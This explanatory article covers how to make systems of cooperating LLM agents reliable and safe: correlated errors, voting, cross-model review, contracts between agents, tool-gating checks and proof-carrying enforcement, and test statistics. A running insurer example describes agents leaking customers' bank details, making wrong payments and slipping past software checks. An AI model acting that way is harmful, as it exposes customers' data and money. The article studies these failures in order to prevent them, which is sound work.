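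Question format also mattered. On multiple-choice graduate-level science questions, at least one model answered each question correctly. When Chen removed the answer options, all the models failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. With many models and only a few options, at least one will usually guess correctly, so a multiple-choice test can make a group of agents look more diverse than it would be on the insurer's forms.

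### One agent reviewing another

A reviewer is useful only if it recognises errors that the first agent did not. Kim, Garg and colleagues marked some models' work against other models' answers. The marking models overstated the accuracy of weaker models because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. This overstatement was especially strong when both models came from the same company. Marking models also understated the accuracy of stronger models, so a weak reviewer may reject correct work.

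Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *a* and *b*, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate is

a × b + ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

The rate at which two agents both fail is the rate expected if their errors were independent, plus an amount due to correlation. Suppose an insurer's first agent accepts 10% of false claims and its reviewer accepts 5%. At a correlation of 0.36, both accept 2.9%. A reviewer from another model family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce the rate to 2.2%. A reviewer that accepted only 2% of false claims would reduce it further, to 1.7%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

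The two correlations come from an experiment with 15 open models, in which Gorbett and colleagues read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors barely fell, from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the judgements, pairing across families slightly increased shared errors. Accuracy often mattered more when choosing a reviewer. The models judged fixed claims separately, so they could share more errors when one model reviews text that another has written to be convincing.

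Some shared errors can be detected without an answer key. The insurer could ask both agents, in separate questions, whether a policy covers a loss and whether it excludes the same loss. If both agents answer yes to both questions, they share an error. The check misses errors that are consistent across the two questions, such as when both agents answer that the policy covers the loss and does not exclude it, but the policy actually excludes it.

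### Three agents voting on chemical hazards

In their hazard-code experiment, Tunctürk and colleagues combined agents of very unequal quality. GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs on substances with several codes, while Gemini-2.5-Flash failed 10% of the time and Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 43% of the time. None of the agents failed on the two substances with a single code.

To estimate the failure rate of the vote, they used

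system failure rate = V + (1 − V) × M

where V is the chance that the voting software fails and M is the chance that at least two agents fail. They set V at 0.1% and assumed that 80% of requests would concern substances with several codes. Because the tests were small, they calculated each agent's failure rate under a range of starting assumptions, which gave a range of results:

| | Estimated failure rate |
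|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Majority vote | 3.6% to 6.2% |

The vote did far better than Qwen and clearly better than Gemini, but probably no better than GPT-5-mini. If GPT-5-mini is almost always right, the main danger is that the other two fail together and outvote it. If the agents failed independently, this would happen on 0.10 × 0.43 = 4.3% of substances with several codes. Because the other two fail so often, the vote would then improve on GPT-5-mini only if GPT-5-mini failed on more than about 8% of these substances.

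If the voting software failed on 5% of requests, the whole system would fail on 8.3% to 10.8% of them, little better than Gemini alone.

Tunctürk and colleagues also allowed for a common cause, defined as a share of the best agent's failures. Raising this share from 0% to 100% increased the top of the system's range only from 6.2% to 7.2%, because the best agent has so few failures. The calculation leaves out any cause that affects only Gemini and Qwen, the two agents most likely to fail together. If their failures overlapped as much as possible, the vote would fail on about 10% of substances with several codes.

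When the researchers counted each substance once, instead of treating its ten runs as separate tests, the ranges widened to 5–41% for the vote and 0.4–34% for GPT-5-mini. Nine substances are too few to tell whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is better. The vote does protect a developer who doesn't yet know which agent is best and might otherwise have chosen Qwen.

This voting method counts votes for each code separately, so if each of the three agents omits a different code, the combined list can be right even though every agent's list is wrong. Choosing one agent's complete list could not correct those errors. Chen's limit applies only to methods that select one of the agents' answers, so a developer may gain by letting agents vote on parts of an answer.

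### A million steps without an error

Voting has worked extremely well on at least one long task. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, so an agent that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would have essentially no chance of finishing without an error.

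Their system, MAKER, uses a new agent for every move. It keeps asking for answers until one answer is *k* votes ahead of all the others. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

For p = 0.999 and k = 3, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle rises to about 99.9%. MAKER used a three-vote lead with GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, and made every move correctly.

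Several features of the puzzle made this possible:

- The prompt supplied a strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out.
- The steps were small and alike. Each agent saw only the current position and the previous move, and longer puzzles did not noticeably raise the error rate per step.
- The software could compare answers exactly, without having to decide whether two differently worded answers meant the same thing.
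- The agents rarely repeated each other's errors. In two test runs on 10,000 steps, no step went wrong both times.

All the votes came from copies of one model, as in the Hanabi experiment with Opus 5.5. But GPT-4.1-mini could do nearly every step of the puzzle, so its errors were mostly accidents, like those of the erratic reading agent. Whether copies of a model fail together depends on the task as well as the model.

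Even here, some errors were shared. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of confusion, so MAKER discarded them and asked again. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. One step still needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. If an agent is more likely to choose a particular wrong answer than the right one at some step, adding votes makes failure more likely, and one such step can make a long task fail.

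The insurer could expect similar benefits when its agents transcribe an amount from a clear form. It should expect smaller benefits when they interpret an ambiguous exclusion, because every copy of the agent may misread it in the same way.

### The claim to tolerate a correlation of 0.99

Patel and colleagues make a much broader claim for voting. Their Six Sigma Agent divides business tasks into small steps and has five to thirteen agents vote on each. They aim to reduce a 5% failure rate per agent to 3.4 failures per million steps, a standard from manufacturing. They state that the design can reach this target even if the correlation between the agents' errors is about 0.99, which would make the evidence on shared errors largely irrelevant.

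Their own formula contradicts this. It gives the failure rate of the vote as at most

(1 − ρ) × I + ρ × p

where p is the failure rate of one agent, ρ is the correlation and I is the failure rate of the vote if errors are independent. The formula describes agents that act as one with probability ρ and independently the rest of the time. At a correlation of 0.99, the term ρ × p alone is 0.99 × 5% = 4.95%, or 49,500 failures per million.

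To find the highest correlation that meets a target T, set the formula equal to T and solve for ρ:

ρ = (T − I) / (p − I)

Even if I were zero, meaning independent errors never defeated the vote, the limit would be 0.0000034 / 0.05 = 0.000068. With thirteen agents, I is about one in a million and the limit is 0.000047. Patel and colleagues give their figure of 0.99 for eleven agents, but eleven agents would miss the target at any correlation, because they would fail 5.8 times per million even with independent errors.

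Patel and colleagues wrote the numerator as p − T instead of T − I, so their formula gives 1 minus the correct answer. A result close to 1 can therefore mean that the agents share almost no errors.

They also report correlations from their own system, which are far above the limit:

| How the agents differ | Correlation | Failures per million with thirteen agents |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.42 | 21,000 |
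| Same model, with varied temperature | 0.18 | 9,000 |
| Different model families | 0.08 | 4,000 |

Pairwise correlation alone doesn't determine how often a majority fails, because the exact rate also depends on the pattern of shared errors. If the difficulty of the steps varied smoothly, following a beta distribution, a correlation of 0.08 would give about 1,900 failures per million, which is still more than 500 times the target.

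Patel and colleagues report reaching 3.4 failures per million in three business uses, but in their appendix they derive the figure from the formula for independent errors and give no count of failures. The formula actually gives 1.0 per million for thirteen agents, and the system doesn't normally use that many. It starts with five and adds more only if fewer than 60% agree, so it would accept a wrong answer shared by three of the first five.

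A fall in the failure rate from 5% to 0.4% would still be a large improvement. But at 0.4%, an insurer processing a million steps should expect about 4,000 failures, and would be badly unprepared if it had planned for three or four.

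## When safe parts make a safe whole

An insurer might tolerate 4,000 failures in a million steps if each one only delayed a payment, but it could not if each one emailed a customer's bank details to a stranger. Until now, "failure" has meant that a system did not meet its requirement on a task. Safety is used here in a narrower sense, to mean that the system never reaches a forbidden state, such as bank details in a stranger's inbox. An agent that refuses every claim is safe in this sense even though it fails at its job, and an agent that pays every claim correctly might still be unsafe because it sends a medical record to the wrong address.

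Nobody can make a language model read every form correctly, so developers have to estimate how often it will fail at that task. But they can sometimes rule out a forbidden state altogether by putting ordinary software between the agents and the tools they would need to reach it. It is less clear whether they can do this one agent at a time.

### Two safe agents and a dangerous combination

Suppose the insurer has a records agent that can read customers' bank details but cannot contact anyone outside the company, and a letters agent that can email anyone but cannot open the records. Neither can leak bank details alone, but if the insurer connects them, they can do so together, even without an attacker. For example, a repair firm asks for "the details of the claim", the records agent returns the whole file, and the letters agent attaches it to a reply.

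Spera (2026) proved a formal version of this pattern in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. The model has a set of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule gives the system a new capability once it has all the capabilities the rule requires. The closure of a set of capabilities is everything the system can reach from that set by applying the rules until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capabilities.

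The smallest example has three capabilities and one rule:

{read bank details, email outsiders} → {leak bank details}

The closure of "read bank details" contains nothing else, and neither does the closure of "email outsiders", because the rule requires both. But the closure of the two together includes the leak, so combining two safe sets has produced an unsafe one.

Joining safe agents can be unsafe only if some capability requires two others at once. If every capability followed from a single other one, one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could.

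Spera examined 900 records of tool use from two public benchmarks to find out how common joint dependencies are. In 42.6% of the records, at least one step needed two or more earlier capabilities together. The share was 47.4% in one benchmark, where an automated rule identified the dependencies, and 36.5% in the other, which came with labels.

These figures measure joint dependencies, which can be harmless. For example, an agent needs both a flight price and a hotel price to calculate the cost of a trip. Spera says the results do not show that any safety incident occurred. They also do not show how often the two halves of a dangerous combination belong to different agents.

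### Whether checking the parts can ever be enough

Spera concludes that when developers check components separately and then join them, the design "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety", however carefully they design each component. If that were always true, the insurer would gain little from examining its agents one by one.

The mathematics is not new, as Spera acknowledges. Logic programming has the same property, and security researchers have long studied how harmless permissions combine into harmful ones. The theorem is correct, but it covers only checks of whether an agent could reach the forbidden state on its own. These checks don't account for anything the agent will later connect to. A check that records more about each agent can support a guarantee about the whole system.

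Spera's paper defines a minimal unsafe set as a set of capabilities that can reach a forbidden state but becomes safe if it loses any one member. Reading bank details and emailing outsiders form such a set. Spera proves that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set. The insurer can therefore list what each agent can do, merge the lists and compute the closure, without running the assembled system. This computation is fast even for large systems. Finding every minimal unsafe set in advance can take much longer, but checking one combination doesn't require finding them all.

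The check can miss a leak if the list of rules is incomplete. For example, if the records agent can write to a calendar that outsiders can read, and nobody has listed this, the closure will not include the leak.

It is also too blunt for many businesses, because it treats connected agents as if each had all of the other's abilities. An insurer needs one agent to read bank details and another to email people, so its system would always count as unsafe. To connect the two agents while keeping bank details out of the emails, the insurer must describe what passes between them.

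### Contracts between agents

The contracts mentioned earlier, which pair a component's assumptions with its guarantees, are called assume-guarantee contracts. The assumptions can cover a component's wider surroundings as well as its input. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives the example of an agent that issues refunds. The agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid information about what the agent may refund, and guarantees that it will stay within the authorised limit.

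An agent keeps its contract if the guarantee is true on every run where the assumption is true. If the policy service supplies a limit of $5,000 instead of $500 and the agent refunds $3,000, the agent has kept its contract. The service has broken the assumption, so retraining the agent would not help.

A good language-model agent may handle the same claim in several acceptable ways, so the guarantee can rarely be one fixed output. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore defines a class of acceptable outcomes, which can include declining to answer or passing the case to a person. It also allows several contracts to refer to one separate document of shared limits, so the insurer could change its maximum payment in one place instead of in four agents' contracts.

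Bhardwaj and colleagues set out four conditions for connecting agent A to agent B:

- *Compatible interfaces.* B accepts every type of output that A produces.
- *A guarantee that implies the next assumption.* What A guarantees, together with what the handoff preserves, makes B's assumption true.
- *Consistent permissions.* Nothing that A may do is forbidden to B.
- *Recovery that keeps the next assumption true.* If A recovers from an error, B's assumption still holds afterwards.

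Compatible interfaces are the easiest to check. If the policy agent returns an excess of "100", the calculation agent has to know whether that means dollars or cents. *ECM Contracts* (2026), which concerns software modules for robots, requires units and coordinate systems to match as well as data types, but a value in the right format can still be wrong.

Checking each agent's guarantee against the next agent's assumption would have caught the earlier problem with the customer whose terms changed the day after the power cut. The policy agent guaranteed the terms in force today, while the calculation agent needed the terms in force on the date of the loss. If the insurer writes down both statements, it can see that the first doesn't imply the second and fix the mismatch before any customer receives the wrong sum. It could have the policy agent guarantee the terms for the date of the loss.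 Repairing one handoff often creates work at the one before it. Here, the policy agent would have to assume that the reading agent supplies the right date, so the reading agent's contract would need to guarantee that.

Taken literally, the condition on permissions is too strict. The insurer wants to let the calculation agent set the amount but forbid the payment agent from changing it, so that no single agent controls the whole payment. This ordinary separation of duties breaks the condition, because A is allowed to do something that B is not. A more useful condition would be that A must not give B any task or data that B isn't allowed to handle. The policy agent could then read medical records, as long as it did not pass them to a payment agent that isn't allowed to see them.

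Recovering from a failure can break an assumption even when every result is right. Suppose the calculation agent sends its answer and then stops responding. The system restarts it, and it sends the same answer again. The payment agent assumes that each claim arrives once, so it pays $300 twice. The insurer could prevent this by giving each claim a number that stays the same after a restart and having the payment agent ignore repeated numbers.

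If the conditions hold at every handoff, the reading agent's guarantee makes the policy agent's assumption true. The policy agent's guarantee then applies, which makes the calculation agent's assumption true, and so on to the payment. This argument depends only on each agent's contract, so safe parts can make a safe whole even if nobody tests every combination.

However, conditions on neighbouring agents do not cover limits on the whole chain. If each of the insurer's four agents may take up to eight hours, any two neighbours finish within a day, but all four could take 32 hours. *ECM Contracts* therefore adds a separate requirement that the chain can still satisfy its overall constraints.

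To prevent the leak of bank details, the contracts also have to rule it out explicitly. Suppose the letters agent's contract assumes only that it will receive text. The records agent supplies text, so the contracts fit together, but the leak is still possible. If the letters agent's contract instead assumes text without bank details, the records agent has to guarantee that it removes them. Until it does, the contracts do not fit and the insurer should not connect the agents.

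Even then, the conclusion depends on the agents keeping their contracts, and a language model told to remove bank details will sometimes leave them in. A developer could estimate how often this happens, but combining estimates for several agents again raises the question of whether their failures are independent. Alternatively, the developer could use something more dependable than a language model to enforce the guarantee.

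### Limits that hold whatever the agent does

Suppose the insurer puts a small program between the records agent and the letters agent. The program passes on the claim number and the sum due, each in a fixed format, and discards everything else. The letters agent then receives no bank details from the records agent, however badly the records agent behaves. Similarly, if only a payment program has the password to the bank account, and that program rejects any payment above $500, a misread claim cannot lead to a payment of $3,900.

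These guarantees depend on a few lines of code instead of a model's judgement. They hold if the rule is right, the code works and the agent has no other route to the data or the money. If the records agent can also save files to a folder that the letters agent reads, data can pass between them without going through the program that is meant to control it.

Rules can also depend on what happened earlier. Xiao and colleagues translate contracts into checkers that follow an agent's tool calls, with no language model involved. If a refund has no prior approval, a checker can block it before the money moves. It can also distinguish a broken guarantee from a broken assumption.

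### Maat

Elina tested Maat, software that checks handoffs, on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Maat takes its rules from a stored record of what the workflow must respect, such as payment limits, customer identities and tax rules. Over 522 trials, Elina corrupted data that the agents would treat as authoritative and compared runs in which Maat was off, only gave warnings, or could stop the work.

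In the health-insurance workflow, one such error raised a payout from the correct €810 to €1,310. Maat stopped the error after one agent had decided the claim and before another could pay it. Maat also caught errors that Elina had not inserted, such as invoice totals that did not match the listed items.

Of Maat's 94 halts, 45 stopped an inserted error and 13 stopped another genuine error. In one, an agent had rightly passed on a case it could not decide. The 35 false alarms mentioned earlier were very unevenly spread:

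| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Score change, genuine halts only | Score change, other halts counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

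The "genuine halts only" column leaves out trials in which Maat stopped the work without a verified reason, so it shows what Maat might achieve with correct rules. The last column is closer to what a user of the tested version would have experienced. Some samples are small, and the hospital figure of +11.1% comes from only nine pairs of trials.

Most of the false alarms had mundane causes. In 22 cases, Maat had carried over a record of trouble from earlier trials, so it required a source for each piece of information but checked the wrong place for it. In eight, it treated a legitimate empty answer, such as a patient with no declared allergies, as missing data. In four, the agents had correctly refused a claim, but Maat compared the payment of zero with the amount due on a valid claim. Because the rules are fixed, an error in one recurs every time it is applied.

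The scores also combine safety with success at the task. A run earned full marks if Maat stopped it for a good reason, even though no customer had received a correct payment. This is a sensible way to measure protection, but the 19.1% improvement in health insurance does not mean that the system paid 19.1% more claims correctly. Elina's original scoring gave full marks in three workflows for any early halt, including false alarms, and Elina has withdrawn the resulting claim that Maat improved all six workflows.

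### Proof-Carrying Contracts

Whoever writes rules like Maat's has to decide in advance which actions to allow. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose that the agent instead prove each action safe before taking it. A program called the Airlock controls all the tools. When the agent wants to use one, the following happens:

1. The agent submits the tool call with a mathematical proof that the contract's limits will hold throughout the call.
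2. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish, so the agent cannot prove something easier.
3. A proof checker examines the proof.
4. If the proof is correct, the Airlock runs the call. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent can revise the proof or choose another action.

The proof must cover every situation consistent with what the agent can see, and every result the tool might produce. Finding such a proof can be hard, but checking it is much easier, so the untrusted agent does the finding.

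Suppose the insurer's contract limits total payments to $10,000 a day, including fees. The system has already committed $9,600, and the bank charges up to $5 per transfer. To pay $300, the payment agent has to prove that

9,600 + 300 + 5 ≤ 10,000

which is true. For a misread claim of $4,000, the total would be 9,600 + 3,900 + 5 = 13,505. No valid proof exists, so the Airlock will refuse the payment however the agent argues for it. Within the daily limit, the agent can choose the size and order of payments freely.

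Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the limits hold at every moment for any agent, even a malicious one, and they have checked their proofs with the proof assistant Lean. The result rests on seven assumptions, none of which requires the agent to behave well:

- The proof checker accepts only correct proofs.
- The Airlock runs as designed.
- The descriptions of the tools cover everything the tools can do.
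- The program that manages the system between the agent's calls respects the limits.
- The Airlock's records match the world.
- The written limits are enough to give the protection that people want.
- The agent cannot act except through the Airlock.

A valid proof does not help if one of these is false. If the bank charges $500 for a transfer when its description allows for $5, the system can exceed the daily limit even though every proof is valid.

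Ciliberto and colleagues also prove that developers can establish guarantees for two tools separately, such as a payment tool and a booking tool, then use them together without proving everything again. This works if running one tool changes the other only in ways the other's guarantee already allows. For example, a bank may complete an earlier transfer while the agent is booking a hotel. This does no harm if the payment tool's description allows for transfers that finish late. As with contracts between agents, the guarantees still hold because each part comes with a statement about its surroundings.

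A limit that applies to several parts together still needs its own argument. If the insurer has two payment tools, each with a daily limit of $6,000, they can pay out $12,000 in a day without either exceeding its limit, so the contract has to limit their combined payments.

So far, the construction covers only one agent working under one contract, not a team of agents each with its own contract. Ciliberto and colleagues also leave practical evaluation to future work, so nobody has yet measured how often agents can find the proofs in time or how much useful work they would complete. The proof is routine arithmetic for a simple spending limit, but it could take much more work for a complicated insurance policy.

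### What enforcement leaves out

The insurer requires each payment to be correct, made only once, and made within a day, but software can enforce only part of this. A program can prevent double payments by recording each payment instruction before sending it and refusing to send the same one again, even if the bank never replied. However, it cannot make the bank complete the first payment. Checks on individual steps can block an action but cannot guarantee that one eventually happens. With a deadline, the software can at least close the case in time and hand it to an employee, although the customer still hasn't been paid.

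Software also cannot enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but does not say that their dates and destinations must match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. They suggest having other agents search for such outcomes before anyone signs, which might help, but they have not tested it. The insurer could also find missing rules in old complaints and audit reports.

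Many mistakes also break no rules. If the reading agent reads $400 as $480, the customer receives $380 instead of $300, which is still within both the $500 maximum and the daily limit. A tighter rule could check the amount against a receipt, but another program or agent would have to read the receipt correctly.

Some rules depend on a judgement that no formula can express. In the travel example, the agent may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10, and the parties agree on a language model and a prompt to produce the ratings. The Airlock can guarantee that every booked hotel has a recorded rating of 7 or more, but the accuracy of the ratings depends on the model. Similarly, if an insurer used a model to decide whether a power cut had spoiled the food, the software would enforce the model's decision whether or not it was correct.

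### Checks that interfere with one another

Adding checks can create new problems, because some checks change the action they inspect. Suppose the reading agent misreads a claim for $4,000 as $400. An approval check lets the payment through, since only payments above $500 need a manager's consent. An evidence check then finds the receipt and corrects the claim to $4,000. Both checks have worked as intended, but $4,000 goes out without a manager's consent.

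*One Gate Is Not Enough* (Besanson, 2026) studies this kind of interference. The remedy is to run every check again on the corrected action. In the example, the approval check would then run on the larger payment and hold it for the manager.

When two checks can both make corrections, their order also matters. Suppose a purchasing agent with a $1,000 budget plans to order 100 items at $5 each, but the true price is $20. If one check corrects the price and another then cuts the order to fit the budget, the company buys 50 items for $1,000. If the budget check runs first, it calculates a cost of $500 and changes nothing. The price correction then raises the cost to $2,000, twice the budget.

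Besanson tried both orders on 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, and the results differed in 86 of them. Developers therefore have to choose the order deliberately. The combinations came from a fixed grid and no language model took part, so this does not show how often the problem would arise in a real company.

Running the checks again would catch the overspending in this example. Besanson proves that one extra round is enough under certain conditions. Among other conditions, repeating a correction must change nothing further, and nothing else can alter the relevant records before the action runs. With three or more corrections, one may make another necessary again, and the proof does not show that this process would end.

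The rule for combining verdicts matters too. If the insurer allows any payment that two of its three checks approve, a payment can go through even though the third check refused it. For limits that must never fail, a refusal from any one check needs to be enough to block the payment.

Vetoes do not help with errors that no check is designed to detect. Besanson inserted two kinds of faulty data outside the coverage of every check, and the combined checks detected neither.

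## Testing the assembled system

Contracts and checks reduce the ways a composed system can fail, but the developer still has to find out how often the whole system gets its tasks right. The most direct way is an end-to-end test, which gives the system a realistic task and compares the final result with the correct one. The insurer would submit a claim form and check that the payment is correct.

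In a test of the assembled system, the agents work on each other's real output instead of clean test inputs, and the handoffs can lose or distort information as they would in use. The developer doesn't have to assume that the agents fail independently, because any tendency to fail together affects the test result.

End-to-end tests can also reveal harm that arises only from combining parts. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five optional components in an agent that answered questions with a small language model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent averaged 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with all five components.

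### Errors behind a correct answer

A correct payment doesn't show that every agent did its job, because errors can cancel out. Suppose the reading agent reads $400 as $500, and the policy agent returns an excess of $200 instead of $100. The calculation agent subtracts the excess and arrives at $300, which is right. If the insurer then corrects only the policy agent's error, the system starts to overpay, and the customer receives $400.

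An error can also be harmless in one test and cause a failure in the next. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately disrupted messages between agents. The disruption reached its target in 15,882 runs. In 1,457 of those, it had a recorded effect on later work, but the run still succeeded. An end-to-end test would count these 1,457 runs as ordinary successes.

To find such errors, the insurer could save the data passed at each handoff and compare a sample with the correct values. It should report these results separately from the payment results. Customers care only about the payment, but the insurer can use handoff errors to see what may go wrong when it changes the system.

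### The mix of tasks

The result of an end-to-end test also depends on the operational profile, the mix of tasks the system handles in use. Suppose the insurer is choosing between two complete systems. The first pays 99% of simple claims and 80% of complicated ones correctly, while the second pays 97% and 92% correctly.

| Share of simple claims | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.1% | 96.8% |
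| 90% | 97.1% | 96.5% |
| 80% | 95.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | 89.5% | 94.5% |

The first system is better as long as more than about 86% of claims are simple. If a large storm brings in many complicated claims, the second is better, although neither system has changed.

The insurer may not know its profile very well. If 2 of its last 10 claims were complicated, a 95% confidence interval for the long-run share runs from about 3% to 56%. The first system's reliability could then be anywhere from 88% to 98%, even if the insurer knew exactly how often the system succeeds on each kind of claim. In the hazard-code experiment, Tunctürk and colleagues' estimate of the vote's failure rate had a range 2.6 percentage points wide when they fixed the share of simple requests at 20%, and 3.8 points wide when they let the share be anywhere from 5% to 35%.

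The test doesn't need the same mix of claims as the profile. The insurer could test 500 claims of each kind and weight the two success rates by the expected mix. It could then recalculate the overall success rate for a new mix without more tests. This works only while the claims within each kind stay the same. If people begin to claim for something the test didn't include, such as spoiled medicine, the insurer has no success rate for those claims.

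### How many tests a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on a share p of tasks. If the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean trials, set this probability to 5% and solve:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

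| Claimed failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 trials in total, and if two fail, they need about 6,300.

A system has to be much more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If it fails on 1 task in 2,000, it has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

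When a test finds a fault, developers usually fix it and test again. The corrected system is a new system, so the count of clean trials has to start again from zero. Even then, some faulty versions will pass by luck. If a developer tests ten versions that each fail on 1 task in 1,000, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them completes 3,000 clean trials.

Someone also has to work out the right answer for every trial. At ten minutes per claim, an employee would need 500 hours to work out the correct payments for 3,000 claims. If the employee overlooks half of the wrong payments, 3,000 apparently clean trials support an upper bound on the error rate of 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000.

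### Repeated runs of the same tasks

It would be easier to run 100 claims 30 times each, which also makes 3,000 runs, but these runs are not independent trials. Suppose the system always fails on 1% of claims and always succeeds on the rest. A random sample of 100 claims has a 37% chance of containing none of the failing claims, in which case all 3,000 runs succeed. The 3/n rule would then put the failure rate below 0.1%, when it is really 1%.

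The value of repeated runs depends on the correlation ρ between two runs of the same task. If a tester runs each of T tasks m times, the runs are worth about as much as this number of independent trials:

effective number = T × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 100 tasks and 30 runs of each, the effective number of independent trials is 3,000 if ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task, is 0. It falls to 194 if ρ is 0.5 and 100 if ρ is 1. The hazard-code experiment had 267 usable runs on nine substances, so its effective number is between 9 and 267. If every run succeeds, there are no failures to estimate ρ from. A cautious insurer would therefore assume ρ is 1, count 3,000 successful runs as 100 trials, and claim only that the failure rate is below 3%.

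Results on different tasks can also be correlated, for example if a slow server affects several in a row. Bhardwaj and colleagues checked for this in their experiments and found that, at worst, it reduced the effective sample size by about 13%. At that rate, 6,000 tasks would give as much information as about 5,200 independent ones.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli showed that testing cannot practically confirm the reliability required of systems like aircraft controls, where engineers want less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand copies running in parallel would still need 34 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected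 redundant programs as a way to reach such rates, because testing could not show that the programs fail independently at rates that low.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that someone who has seen a program run for a thousand hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should expect only about a 50% chance that it will run for another thousand. To be confident that it will run for a billion hours, a person would have to be almost convinced of this before the test began. They also considered other evidence, such as good development practices and experience with earlier products, but found it too weak to provide this confidence.

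Neither paper rules out more modest claims. The insurer can test for an error rate of 1 wrong payment in 1,000, at some expense, and may not need a lower one.

One reply to the problem of very low rates is to rely on a part that might have no faults at all. In 2012, Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems in which a complicated part does the work and a much simpler part can stop it. If the developer's doubts about the two parts are unrelated, then

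P(both fail on a task) ≤ P(complicated part fails) × P(simple part has a fault)

Suppose the insurer's agents try to make a payment above the $500 limit on 1 claim in 1,000, and the program enforcing the limit has a 1% chance of containing a fault. The probability of such a payment going out is then at most 1 in 100,000 per claim. To show this by testing alone, the insurer would need about 300,000 trials without such a payment. But the 1% estimate has to come from a proof or a careful inspection, and the result covers only payments above the limit.

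### Stopping when the numbers look good

The 3/n rule also assumes that the developer sets the number of trials beforehand. In practice, a team may watch a dashboard and launch the system when the figures look good enough.

Suppose the insurer wants to show that fewer than 5% of claims go wrong, but the true rate is exactly 5%. An ordinary 95% confidence bound would support the claim after 59 trials with no failures, 93 with at most one, 124 with at most two, or 153 with at most three. If the team chooses one of these plans in advance, it wrongly approves the system at most 5% of the time. But if it starts with 59 trials and continues to the next target each time it misses one, it has a 10.6% chance of approving the system at one of the four. This probability rises with each added target, and a team that kept adding them indefinitely would almost certainly approve the system eventually.

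Sequential tests allow for repeated looks at the data. The best known, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, compares two possibilities, such as a system that is 95% reliable and one that is 85% reliable. It works like this:

1. The developer starts with a score of 1.
2. After each success, the developer multiplies the score by 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, because a success is that much more likely from the better system.
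3. After each failure, the developer multiplies it by 0.05/0.15, or one third.
4. If the score reaches 20, the developer approves the system.

The system is approved after 27 successes if it has no failures, and each failure adds about ten to the number of successes needed. If the system is only 85% reliable, its score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching the 20 needed for approval, however often the team checks it.

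Bhardwaj and colleagues calculate that this sequential test needs about 58 sessions on average, compared with 184 for a test of fixed size. This comparison overstates the saving, because the 184 comes from a general formula for measuring any success rate to within ten percentage points, which is more precision than the decision requires. A fixed test designed to separate 85% from 95%, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction, needs 93 sessions. The sequential test therefore saves about 40% of the sessions, rather than about 70%.

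Wald's test requires the developer to name the better rate in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues use a more general "anytime-valid" test, in which the score after each task changes by a factor of

1 + λ × (y − p₀)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, p₀ is the reliability the system has to exceed, and λ is a number that the developer chooses before seeing the result. The test does not require the tasks to be independent. It requires only that, if the system is inadequate, its chance of success on the next task never exceeds p₀, whatever has happened so far.

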